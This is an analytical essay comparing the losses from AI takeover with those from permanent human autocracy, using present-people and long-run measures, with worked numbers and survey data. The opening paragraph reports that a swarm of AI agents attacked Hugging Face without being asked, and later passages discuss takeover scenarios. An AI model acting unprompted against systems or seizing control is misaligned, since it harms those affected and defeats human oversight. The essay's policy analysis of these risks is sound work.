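Amodei is less clear when he compares the dangers. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. He expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI improves, but gives no figure for an AI takeover. He also gives no figure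 for a Chinese lead, which he says would put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Comparing that dominance with the dollar damage doesn't show that autocracy is far worse than AI takeover, because a botnet is not an AI takeover, and military dominance becomes human autocracy only if China uses it to rule the world and never loses control.

Amodei has two reasons to fear a Chinese lead, and the loss ratio matters for only one of them. He expects Chinese projects to take risks with misaligned AI that American companies are careful to avoid. If so, slowing down too much would make both AI takeover and autocracy more likely, and there would be no trade-off. His other reason is that China could dominate the democracies even if its AI stayed under control. Suppose that slowing down for two years longer than the American lead would cut the chance of AI takeover by four points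 and raise the chance of permanent Chinese rule over the world by five. The longer slowdown would then be worthwhile if the ratio were above 1.25. When an AI takeover kills everyone, the present-people ratio is 10 for an autocrat who shares life-extending medicine with the world, and about 1.2 for a Chinese autocrat who shares it only with China. The minister who counts living people would therefore slow down if she expected the first kind of autocrat, and would narrowly decide against it if she expected the second.

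Amodei mentions the world, but many people who make this argument may be thinking mainly of their own country. An American under the patriotic Chinese autocrat would lose 1,360 of the 1,400 years she could have had. For Americans alone, an AI takeover that killed everyone would be only 1.03 times as bad as his rule. Under an American autocrat who looked after his compatriots, each American would lose the equivalent of 140 years. An official who counts only Americans should therefore think the Chinese ruler nearly ten times as bad as the American one. Someone who counts all living people should think the Chinese ruler slightly better, because he has more compatriots to look after. On the cosmic measure, the ruler's nationality matters only if it affects how he uses the stars.

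American officials use stronger language than Amodei but say less about which measure they use. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, considers China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Neither man says what Americans or anyone else would lose, or for how long. But Bessent added that the defence budget would no longer protect the country, which suggests that he meant US security in the near future.

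Taken literally, "no day after tomorrow" means that a Chinese victory would be a total loss. An AI takeover could then be no worse, and the ratio no higher than 1, unless the takeover led to fates worse than death. On this reading, it would be right to accept a one-point rise in the risk of AI takeover to cut the chance of a Chinese victory by one point. Bessent probably wouldn't agree to this trade. He wasn't discussing AI takeover, and his audience seems to have been Americans who object to new data centres near their homes.

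Beliefs about total victory also affect whether rivals can agree to stop. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players in a race each decide whether to pause. The result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, which can exceed the value of winning, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. An agreement makes sense in the fewest cases when the winner's advantage is at its maximum, as Trump's and Bessent's remarks imply it is. In one region of the model, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see losing control as worse relative to winning, but not if it has fewer chips.

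China's leaders would treat an American victory as the disaster when calculating that ratio. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman answered Amodei by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold other countries back. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 warning that China might respond by moving against Taiwan. If he is right, racing risks deaths that Amodei's comparison leaves out. Those deaths would matter a great deal on the present-people measure but very little on the cosmic one, unless the war ended civilisation.

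Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese government. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei says China would dominate "even if" its projects kept AI under control. But Bauschard is right that a Chinese lead falls far short of world domination. China could have the best model for a month, or be ahead in robots and behind in cyberdefence. Bauschard wants people who fear a lead to say which capability they mean, how big the gap would be and how long it would last.

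Other versions of the race argument come closer to the definition of human autocracy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* warns that authoritarians could use superintelligence for "world conquest, and to enforce total control internally". It adds that no past dictatorship was permanent, but superintelligence could lock in a dictator's power by removing nearly every threat to his rule. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic says that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. This argument leaves open whose interests the rules would serve and how long they would last.

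In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for going further than Amodei. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that fails and China seems determined to race, they would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in the United States alone won't be enough.

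The stated aim of AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to minimise existential risk, which on Bostrom's definition includes both AI takeover and the worst autocracies. Anyone who simply minimises the total chance of such outcomes is treating them as equally bad, a ratio of 1. They would reject the longer slowdown in the example, which added five points to one risk and took four from the other. Kumari reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company as the two major risks, apparently without ranking them.

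### One Western project or several

Forethought judged that merging the Western AGI projects would probably be bad, and its researchers gave reasons that fit both measures. They wrote that concentrated power is a major way to "lose out on a lot of the value of the future", which almost restates the cosmic measure. They also thought it unfair that most people would have "less influence and less chance to flourish". They worried that a single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would miss out on tools that could greatly improve people's lives. These last two are losses to people alive at the time.

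Their conclusion doesn't depend on a precise ratio, because they think a merger would do little to prevent AI takeover. It would end the race between Western companies, but teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Separate companies also sometimes compete to look safer. China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal the American project's models. The merger might give the United States a bigger lead, which would leave time to pause at the most dangerous stage, but a government that had set up the project to beat China might find it politically hard to stop.

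Suppose, then, that the merger cut the chance of AI takeover by half a percentage point and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by three points. It would be worthwhile only if AI takeover were more than six times as bad as permanent dictatorship. Forethought's researchers acknowledge that the relative size of the risks is unclear, and they ask whether anyone should prefer a world that is more likely to beat China but also more likely to slide into dictatorship. They raise a comparison that most such arguments skip, but they don't answer the question.

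A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought their case depended entirely on a low chance of AI takeover, which they had not modelled. Concentrated power is dangerous in the way they describe only if people control the AI. If the AI systems are likely to take over anyway, it matters much less how many people were in charge of them beforehand.

An example with invented numbers supports the commenter. Suppose the merger cuts the chance of AI takeover by a tenth of its original value but, in futures without a takeover, raises the chance of human autocracy from 5% to 15%.

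| Chance of AI takeover without the merger | Cut in that chance | Rise in the chance of autocracy | Loss ratio needed to justify the merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 9.2 points | 9.2 |
| 30% | 3 points | 7.5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 8 points | 3.2 points | 0.4 |

For living people, the loss is 0.75 under AI takeover and 0.109 under the kind autocrat, so the minister who counts them puts the ratio of the two losses at 6.9. The minister who counts the long-run future puts it at 0.89. Both vote against the merger if the chance of AI takeover is 10%, and both vote for it at 80%. They disagree only at intermediate chances such as 30%, where the minister who counts living people would merge and the other would not. So the commenter is right that the chance of AI takeover can decide the question, and the choice of measure may make no difference to someone whose estimate is very low or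 very high.

Another commenter thought Forethought had left out the strongest argument for merging. Each AGI project is like a draw from an urn of safe and dangerous AI systems, and one dangerous draw may be enough for catastrophe. If each of five projects had a 5% chance of producing an AI that took over, the chance that at least one did would be 23%. Merging them would cut it to 5%. With the same assumptions about autocracy as before, the merger would need a ratio of only 0.6, and both ministers would support it. This calculation overstates the benefit if the companies use similar methods, because their systems would then tend to be safe or dangerous together. The argument also works only if offence beats defence, so that four safe systems can't stop a dangerous fifth.

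Someone else who had been drafting a similar analysis stopped weighing the benefits of a merger because they expected the current American government to put someone who ignored the dangers in charge of the project. On that view, the merger would raise the risk of both AI takeover and human takeover, so it would be unjustified however the losses from the two compare.

### Leaving an autocracy a share of the stars

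An agreement with China might slow the AI race and lower the chance of AI takeover, but China would want something in return. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to deals that let an autocracy do whatever it likes with a share of the universe, perhaps proportional to its population. A dictator could gain arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² future people as his country settled its part of deep space. The writer mentions "things like plan A", probably meaning the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international effort to pace AI.

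The post clearly counts future people over the whole long run, but its baseline is harder to find. It asks for ways to avoid permanent dictatorship that are not "significantly more catastrophic in other ways". This acknowledges that refusing a deal may also be dangerous, but the post does not indicate how dangerous.

Comparing the death toll of an AI takeover with a number like 10⁵² future people can mislead, because it sets the takeover's effect on one generation against the autocracy's effect on the whole future. With eight billion deaths on one side and 10⁵² people on the other, the dictator seems worse by a factor of about 10⁴². An AI takeover would also decide what happened to those 10⁵² people, or prevent them from existing, and it would do so across the whole universe instead of one country's share.

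Fractions avoid the problem. China has about 17% of the world's population. Suppose the agreement gives its ruler 17% of space, he gets only a tenth of the value that free people would have got from it, and everything else goes as in the good outcome. The agreement loses

0.17 × 0.9 = 0.153

of long-run value. The AI takeover in the earlier example loses 0.8, so the agreement is worth signing if it cuts the chance of AI takeover by more than 19 points. If the ruler got six-tenths of the possible value from his share, a cut of 8.5 points would be enough. If he filled his share with misery as intense as the good that free people would have created, it would take 42.5 points.

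That calculation assumes that without the agreement no autocrat would get any part of space. If the alternative is a race in which an autocrat has a 50% chance of taking the whole universe, refusing to sign loses 0.45, about three times as much as the agreement, before counting the risk of AI takeover. According to the post, dictators might not pursue harmful ends, in which case the damage might be tiny compared with the good others did with their shares.

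The deal looks much better on the present-people measure. Nobody outside China is worse off, and Chinese citizens lose mainly the hope of a freer government. If this makes their lives a tenth worse, the average loss across the world is 0.017. An AI takeover loses 0.75, so the agreement is worth signing if it cuts the risk of takeover by more than 2.3 percentage points. If the ministers expected the ruler to waste his share, a cut of ten points would lead the one who counts present people to sign and the one who counts the long-run future to refuse.

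The writer finds the arrangement "profoundly sketchy" even if all of the dictator's subjects have good lives, and neither measure quite captures this objection. Those subjects would probably never exist without the agreement, so on a person-affecting view it harms none of them, and a total utilitarian would count their lives as a gain. The objection makes more sense as a claim like Pettit's, that it is wrong to put people at a master's mercy, however kindly he treats them.

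### "Everyone dies"

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the case for a worldwide halt in terms of living people, who would be the ones to die, and soon. The argument compares that outcome with life as it is now, because a halt means no superintelligence. If the halt doesn't increase the danger of autocracy, the argument doesn't need a loss ratio either.

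How long a halt the warning can justify depends on the measure. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person has 40 years left now and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. Suppose that safety research during the halt reduces the risk of a launch killing everyone to zero, the most favourable assumption possible. Someone who counts only the years that living people can expect would still want the halt to end before too many of them had died of other causes. The table shows the longest halt that beats launching at once.

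| Risk that launching now kills everyone | Longest worthwhile halt |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 years |
| 25% | 12 years |
| 50% | 29 years |
| 90% | 104 years |
| 98% | no limit |

Yudkowsky and Soares think death is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so they can support a halt of any length on either measure. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can't do so if she counts only life-years, but she can on the cosmic measure, because by Bostrom's figures reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. Lifland wants to stop "existentially dangerous" AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and expects this to take many years. For anyone with a moderate estimate of the risk, that wait is much easier to defend by counting future generations, or living people's wish that humanity continue, than by counting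 years of life.

People who warn that everyone will die may care more about something else. Soares, for example, cares mainly about the long-run future, and would presumably still want a halt if he became convinced that a takeover would spare everyone. A voter who supported the halt to save her children might change her mind. The warning is still honest, because Soares does expect people to die. But evidence about whether AI systems would kill people bears mostly on the public argument, which is about people alive today, and less on his own main reason, which is about the long-run future.

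Amodei has complained about "doomerism", and he wrote in a January 2026 essay that some people had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks this misrepresents people who are more worried than Amodei. He sums up the essay's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to say so too plainly. Part of this disagreement could be about measures, though neither writer says which one he has in mind. On the present-people measure, a 10% risk of everyone dying justifies a halt of at most four years, so a long halt would need much stronger evidence, whereas on the cosmic measure it would already be justified.

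In November, Amodei (2026) gave another reason to resist the choice between building AI and stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks it is wrong to treat AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair objection to using the break-even probability as if the risk were fixed. But the comparison is still needed, because the care he recommends takes time and he still says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How much time he would give up to prevent that depends on how bad he thinks their victory would be.

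A halt would also need someone to enforce it, and the leaders of a body able to find and stop every secret AI project in the world might misuse that power. Suppose a temporary halt cut the chance of AI takeover from 95% to 5% but brought a 10% chance of human autocracy. The halt would be worthwhile if takeover were more than 0.11 times as bad as autocracy, which almost anyone would accept. If the halt instead cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 5%, takeover would have to be more than twice as bad.

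### Setting priorities

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, ranks power-seeking AI as its top problem and describes concentrated human power as among the most pressing. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) gives its reasons for worrying about the latter. Some concern people alive at the time. Most would have "no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives and futures", and the rulers could commit atrocities like those of the Khmer Rouge. Other reasons concern the long run. AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death, the first country to reach space might control it indefinitely, and humanity could "miss out on really good futures" because nobody was left to question the rulers' morality.

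Her profile switches between the measures without adding the two kinds of loss together. The Khmer Rouge example sounds like a claim about scale, but a quarter of Cambodia's population is a tiny part of the long-run future. A regime that murdered a quarter of humanity and then fell might lose little of that future, while a kind ruler who never allowed any change could lose far more. Readers might easily picture the Khmer Rouge lasting for ever, which is the worst case on both measures and much less likely than either kind of loss by itself.

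Hadshar notes that the verdict can depend on what one counts. She allows that a future of concentrated power might turn out all right "on some metrics, such as material abundance", since rulers could let everyone be rich, but she doesn't find this very convincing. She also gives weight to the intuition that handing the future to a few people is wrong, an intuition that doesn't depend on whether one counts present people or the long-run future.

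The ranking doesn't imply a loss ratio, because 80,000 Hours could put AI takeover first for being worse, for being more likely, or because people know better how to prevent it. Its case for working on concentrated power depends only on the problem being large and few people working on it. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of a few dozen people in a handful of organisations working on it, and of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. Some of the remedies she favours, such as audits for hidden loyalties, guard against both AI and human takeover, so the case for them doesn't require comparing the two.

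Others do involve a comparison, because they would move power from one group of people to another. More government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to seize power and might make it easier for an official. Her invented scenario shows how the argument about racing China can also help executives gain power. In it, the government merges American AI projects to stop China from overtaking them. When the president tries to block a later merger, economic models predict that China will win if he succeeds, so he gives up. By 2035 a few executives can dictate terms to other countries.

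In an online discussion of power concentration, one commenter replied that some concentration is necessary because AI may make it cheap to design weapons that are hard to defend against. One example is *mirror life*, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which could plausibly threaten everyone on Earth. The commenter argues that preparing defences won't be enough because they would have to work against every such weapon, that deterrence fails once thousands of people can build one, and that monitoring every laboratory would take as much power as controlling AI itself. The commenter concludes that the safest course is for a few governments to keep the most capable AI to themselves and stop everyone else from building it.

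The commenter then argues that even the worst concentration of power would be bearable. A single person who controlled the reachable universe would need only a little altruism to give "everyone on earth very high welfare lives". The main drawback would be that it "limits upside", for instance by ending moral progress, while unrestricted spread of AI would lead to mass death. The commenter gives the long-run loss under a dictator little weight because living people would be comfortable, but judges the alternative by its deaths. The commenter also compares dictatorship with a world in which everyone can make such weapons, which is far worse than the good outcome.

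The commenter's ranking is reasonable on the present-people measure. If a weapon killed 90% of people, the loss would be at least 0.9, against 0.109 under the kind autocrat. On the cosmic measure, the ranking could easily be reversed. Very little of the long-run future's value might be lost if the survivors rebuilt, as Parfit assumes they would after a war that killed 99% of people, whereas most of it might be lost under a ruler who stopped moral progress forever. The commenter's ranking holds on the cosmic measure only if the weapons are likely to leave nobody alive, or nobody able to recover. Mirror life might be such a weapon, but the commenter doesn't distinguish such weapons from those that kill billions but leave survivors who could recover.

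One can argue for keeping AI in few hands without claiming that dictators are tolerable. The commenter proposes keeping the most capable systems under broad political control, for example by having Congress vote on their goals or by letting the systems consult digital stand-ins for every voter. Forethought's researchers, discussing a single Western project, asked what would stop its leaders from ignoring such checks once they held huge amounts of power. The commenter would give legislators more insight and control while the government was still building the systems, and might train the AI to follow some rules whatever its owners wanted. Both safeguards would have to be in place before the monopoly was complete, because afterwards nobody outside it could insist on them.

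## Which measure should guide public decisions

A minister who privately cares most about the long-run future still has a democratic reason to use the present-people measure at work, because she spends other people's money and answers to voters, all of whom are alive today. If she raised taxes or accepted a higher risk of disaster for the sake of people who might live in a million years, she would be burdening citizens for a goal that many of them don't share.

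### Pricing a catastrophe

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to count the interests of living people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose using it for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Officials estimate what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, often from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, and approve a policy if its benefits are worth more than it costs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

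Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they calculate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. The world's population will stay below nine billion until 2035, so if such an event happens, each person's chance of dying in it is at least five in nine. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

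Shulman and Thornley then list precautions, such as prototype vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost under $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value per life. Discounting by 7% a year, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the precautions would be worth their cost even if officials ignored everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley don't fully defend their judgement that the risk would fall by a tenth of a point, but the precautions would still break even at about 0.06 points.

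The method works less well for large changes in risk. At the same price, cutting the risk by ten percentage points would be worth $128 trillion, more than four years of US output, but the amount Americans can pay is limited by their wealth. A merger of AI companies or a long halt could shift the chance of AI takeover by several percentage points, so a dollar figure for either would not be very reliable.

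### Whose losses count

The main calculation counts only Americans, though Shulman and Thornley think there is a case for including foreigners. When a commenter complained that Bostrom's person-affecting stance was an obviously bad basis for society's decisions, Bostrom replied that societies usually decide on a much narrower basis. Voters and governments, he said, give little weight to people who might live in future millennia and relatively little to living people in other countries. If he is right, a government that adopted the present-people measure would take more people into account than governments do now, though that might still not be enough.

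Cost-benefit analysis can also leave out some of what people have to lose. About 1% of people die when the kind autocrat who doesn't settle space takes power, compared with 50% in the AI takeover. If officials count only deaths, AI takeover is 50 times as bad as his rule, and they should accept him once the chance of a takeover exceeds 2%. The present-people measure, which also counts what survivors lose, gives a ratio of 6.9 and a threshold of 14.5%. Officials who applied the standard method without adjusting it would put far too low a value on people's freedom.

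Shulman and Thornley propose that officials adjust cost-benefit analysis to include *altruistic willingness to pay*, meaning what citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. Officials could also ask what citizens would pay to keep elections for themselves and their grandchildren, though few people have tried to put a price on that.

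The democratic argument also gives a reason, independent of any ratio, to refuse the benevolent autocrat. Voters let a government decide for them partly because they can replace it. A government that handed power to a permanent ruler would end the arrangement that gave it the right to decide. Even a referendum wouldn't obtain the consent of people who voted no or were born later. An AI takeover would end the arrangement too, so this reason weakens as a takeover becomes more likely.

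### The case for the long run

A bad tax law lasts until later voters repeal it, which is one reason democracies can get away with paying little attention to people who can't vote yet. Nobody can repeal either kind of takeover. If an autocrat's subjects have ordinary lifespans, then within about a century hardly anyone under his rule will ever have had a vote, and his regime could last for thousands of centuries after that. To object to this, a minister doesn't have to think it good to create extra happy people. She only has to care about whoever ends up living under him. (A strict person-affecting view rules out even this objection, because of the non-identity problem.)

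Longtermists, who are especially concerned with making the long-run future go well, have a more ambitious argument, which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. The version Shulman and Thornley set out starts, like Bostrom's argument, from the enormous number of good lives the future could hold. It concludes that making the loss of that future slightly less likely would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today.

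Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify policies too extreme for a democracy. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that posed even very small risks. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never rejoin the rest of the world and would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and most citizens would stop supporting the government.

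They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because cost-benefit analysis already justifies most of the best ways to prevent extinction, which save many lives in the near term, and each further precaution has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

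This reassurance doesn't apply to the kind autocrat. A one-percentage-point cut in the chance of AI takeover would save 1.65 million American lives on average, while the same cut in the chance of his rule would save 33,000. On the cosmic measure, preventing his rule is slightly more valuable than preventing the takeover. A government that paid only to save lives would do very little to stop him, and if he took power, the long-run future would lose nine-tenths of its value.

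Ord argued online that the longtermist argument need not lead to extreme sacrifices. He said that many moral views consider it especially bad for one generation to end humanity for good, and think preventing this is worth a lot of extra effort. Some hold this because of humanity's past and others because of its future. A government that agreed could spend more on preventing this than cost-benefit analysis recommends, without building the colonies. But this belief would give it no clear reason to stop an autocrat who let humanity survive.

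Counting only living people can also lead to extreme conclusions. One of Bostrom's critics argued that if earlier generations had reasoned as his model does, they would have risked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Even if no earlier generation had a realistic prospect of curing ageing, governments need a rule that is safe when the people applying it wrongly believe they have one.

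### Adding the two measures together

Someone who sees merit in both measures could weight the losses under each and add them up. The table shows the totals for the AI takeover and the kind autocrat.

| Weight on the cosmic measure | Loss from AI takeover | Loss from the kind autocrat | Loss ratio | Accept him if the chance of AI takeover is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 6.9 | 14.5% |
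| 10% | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.97 | never |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | never |

The cosmic measure needs more than about 86% of the weight before the autocrat becomes the worse outcome. The weights are manageable only because both losses are expressed as fractions. If the minister adds up lives instead, the long run dominates. On Bostrom's cautious figures, settled space could hold about 10³⁰ lives over time. Even if she thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that unborn people matter as much as living ones, the long run still counts for 10¹⁸ expected lives against eight billion living people. She will therefore reject the kind autocrat, as she would if she used the cosmic measure alone.

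Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that this problem is general. Suppose someone weights each moral theory by how likely she thinks it is to be true, then picks the option with the highest expected value. When enough possible lives are at stake, she will act like a total utilitarian, or like someone with a closely related view, even if she thinks total utilitarianism is probably false.

She can prevent this by capping the value of the long run. Suppose she gives the cosmic measure a 1% chance of being right and caps the value of the whole future at 100 times the value of the lives of everyone now alive. The two measures then get about equal weight, and she should accept the kind autocrat if the chance of AI takeover is above 65%. If the cap is above about 630, she should never accept him, but it is hard to think of a reason for choosing a cap of 500 over one of 800.

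### A parliament of moral views

Toby Newberry and Ord proposed another approach in 2021, a *moral parliament*. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. In the version they favour, an option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a small group has some bargaining power. Bostrom has said that the person-affecting stance in his model might be one caucus in such a parliament.

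Suppose 60 delegates in a parliament count living people, 40 count the long run, and the chance of AI takeover is 30%. For the 60, accepting the kind autocrat cuts the expected loss from 0.225 to 0.109. For the 40, it raises the expected loss from 0.24 to 0.90. Without bargaining, the parliament would accept him with 60% probability. But the 40 have much more at stake by their own measure, so they would concede a lot on other issues to have him refused.

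One deal would let him rule if he promised to settle the stars. The 60 would agree, since they care little about the stars, but nobody could hold him to the promise once he had unchecked power. A deal to refuse him is easier to keep, because the government would still exist to honour it. The 40 could offer to move money into AI safety from projects that do little for people now alive, such as shelters for rebuilding civilisation. If that brought the chance of AI takeover below 14.5%, the 60 would lose nothing by refusing him.

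Choosing the number of delegates takes as much guesswork as choosing weights. But mistakes should matter less, because even ten delegates in a hundred could bargain hard over the question they cared about most.

### Requiring both

A simpler approach is to adopt only policies that reduce expected loss on both measures. Audits for hidden loyalties easily qualify, but handing power to a kind autocrat to prevent AI takeover never does, because his rule is worse than takeover on the cosmic measure. A government that took this approach would refuse him even if a takeover were almost certain.

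The rule also favors whatever policy is already in place. The merger in the earlier example cuts the chance of AI takeover by two points and raises the chance of autocracy by five. If the autocrat would be kind, the minister who counts the long run blocks it. But if an earlier government has already merged the companies, the minister who counts living people blocks splitting them up, because that would raise the chance of takeover by two points. Two countries whose ministers hold the same views could therefore follow the same rule and end up with opposite policies.

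Shulman and Thornley recommend a similar compromise. They want longtermists in politics to commit to cost-benefit analysis, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay for the long run, and not to push for more in private. Otherwise, they fear, people will suspect longtermists of wanting to impose burdens on the living and will shut them out. Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to care more about the future. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like shelters. One reader thought that cost-benefit arguments sway civil servants but bore or repel many voters. Another reply was that cost-benefit analysis only sets the standard a policy has to meet, and campaigners can give other reasons for the policy.

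The compromise suits pandemics, where both sides want the same vaccines. Between AI takeover and a kind autocrat, they want opposite things.

### What the public weighs

The commenter who objected to Bostrom's stance thought citizens cared a good deal about the long run. The commenter pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be appalled at the thought of everyone becoming infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on comforts for the current population, and may take more from later generations through debt than they give back. Both could be right, since people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care whether there are any.

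Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about his three outcomes. They asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's middle case killed 99%, but they lowered the figure to make recovery seem plausible.) People who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Other participants answered altered versions of the question. The table shows the share who thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit did.

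| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Among people who put reducing existential risk first, 86% gave Parfit's answer to the basic question, though only 28 of them answered it.

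Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people think first of the victims and overlook the long run unless prompted. A government that follows people's unprompted views would mostly count the living, but many citizens might give the future much more weight after thinking about it. The version describing a future with no wars, crime or sadness probably exaggerates this shift. The sterility version is closest to the case of the kind autocrat, since living people survive but humanity loses its long-run future. Even in that version, most people in both countries thought the first difference was greater.

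Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people want to prevent extinction but rarely put it first. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%. Another American group ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet the median American in the first group wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on it, something like $12 trillion a year, which is about 300 times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's precautions. A short lesson in multiplying probabilities by stakes did not change people's priorities. Officials would struggle to put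 a figure on altruistic willingness to pay from answers this inconsistent.

Surveys about AI come closer to comparing the two takeovers. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes how 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI in October 2025. Authoritarian control came third, concentration of power fifth, giving up more and more control to AI systems seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. Many of the middle ranks are too close to tell apart, but people were clearly more worried about authoritarian control than about superintelligence. They may have been judging which was more likely, since the survey described authoritarian control mainly as government surveillance, which already exists.

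The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The reasons against building advanced AI that drew the most support were human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The report also cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 74% of Americans were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies and 37% that it could end the human race. A company with too much power is far less bad than a permanent world dictator, so the gap doesn't show that people would prefer AI takeover to human autocracy.

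None of these polls asked people whether an AI takeover or a human one would be worse if it happened. Researchers could add that question to Schubert and colleagues' design and vary how the ruler treats living people and uses the stars.
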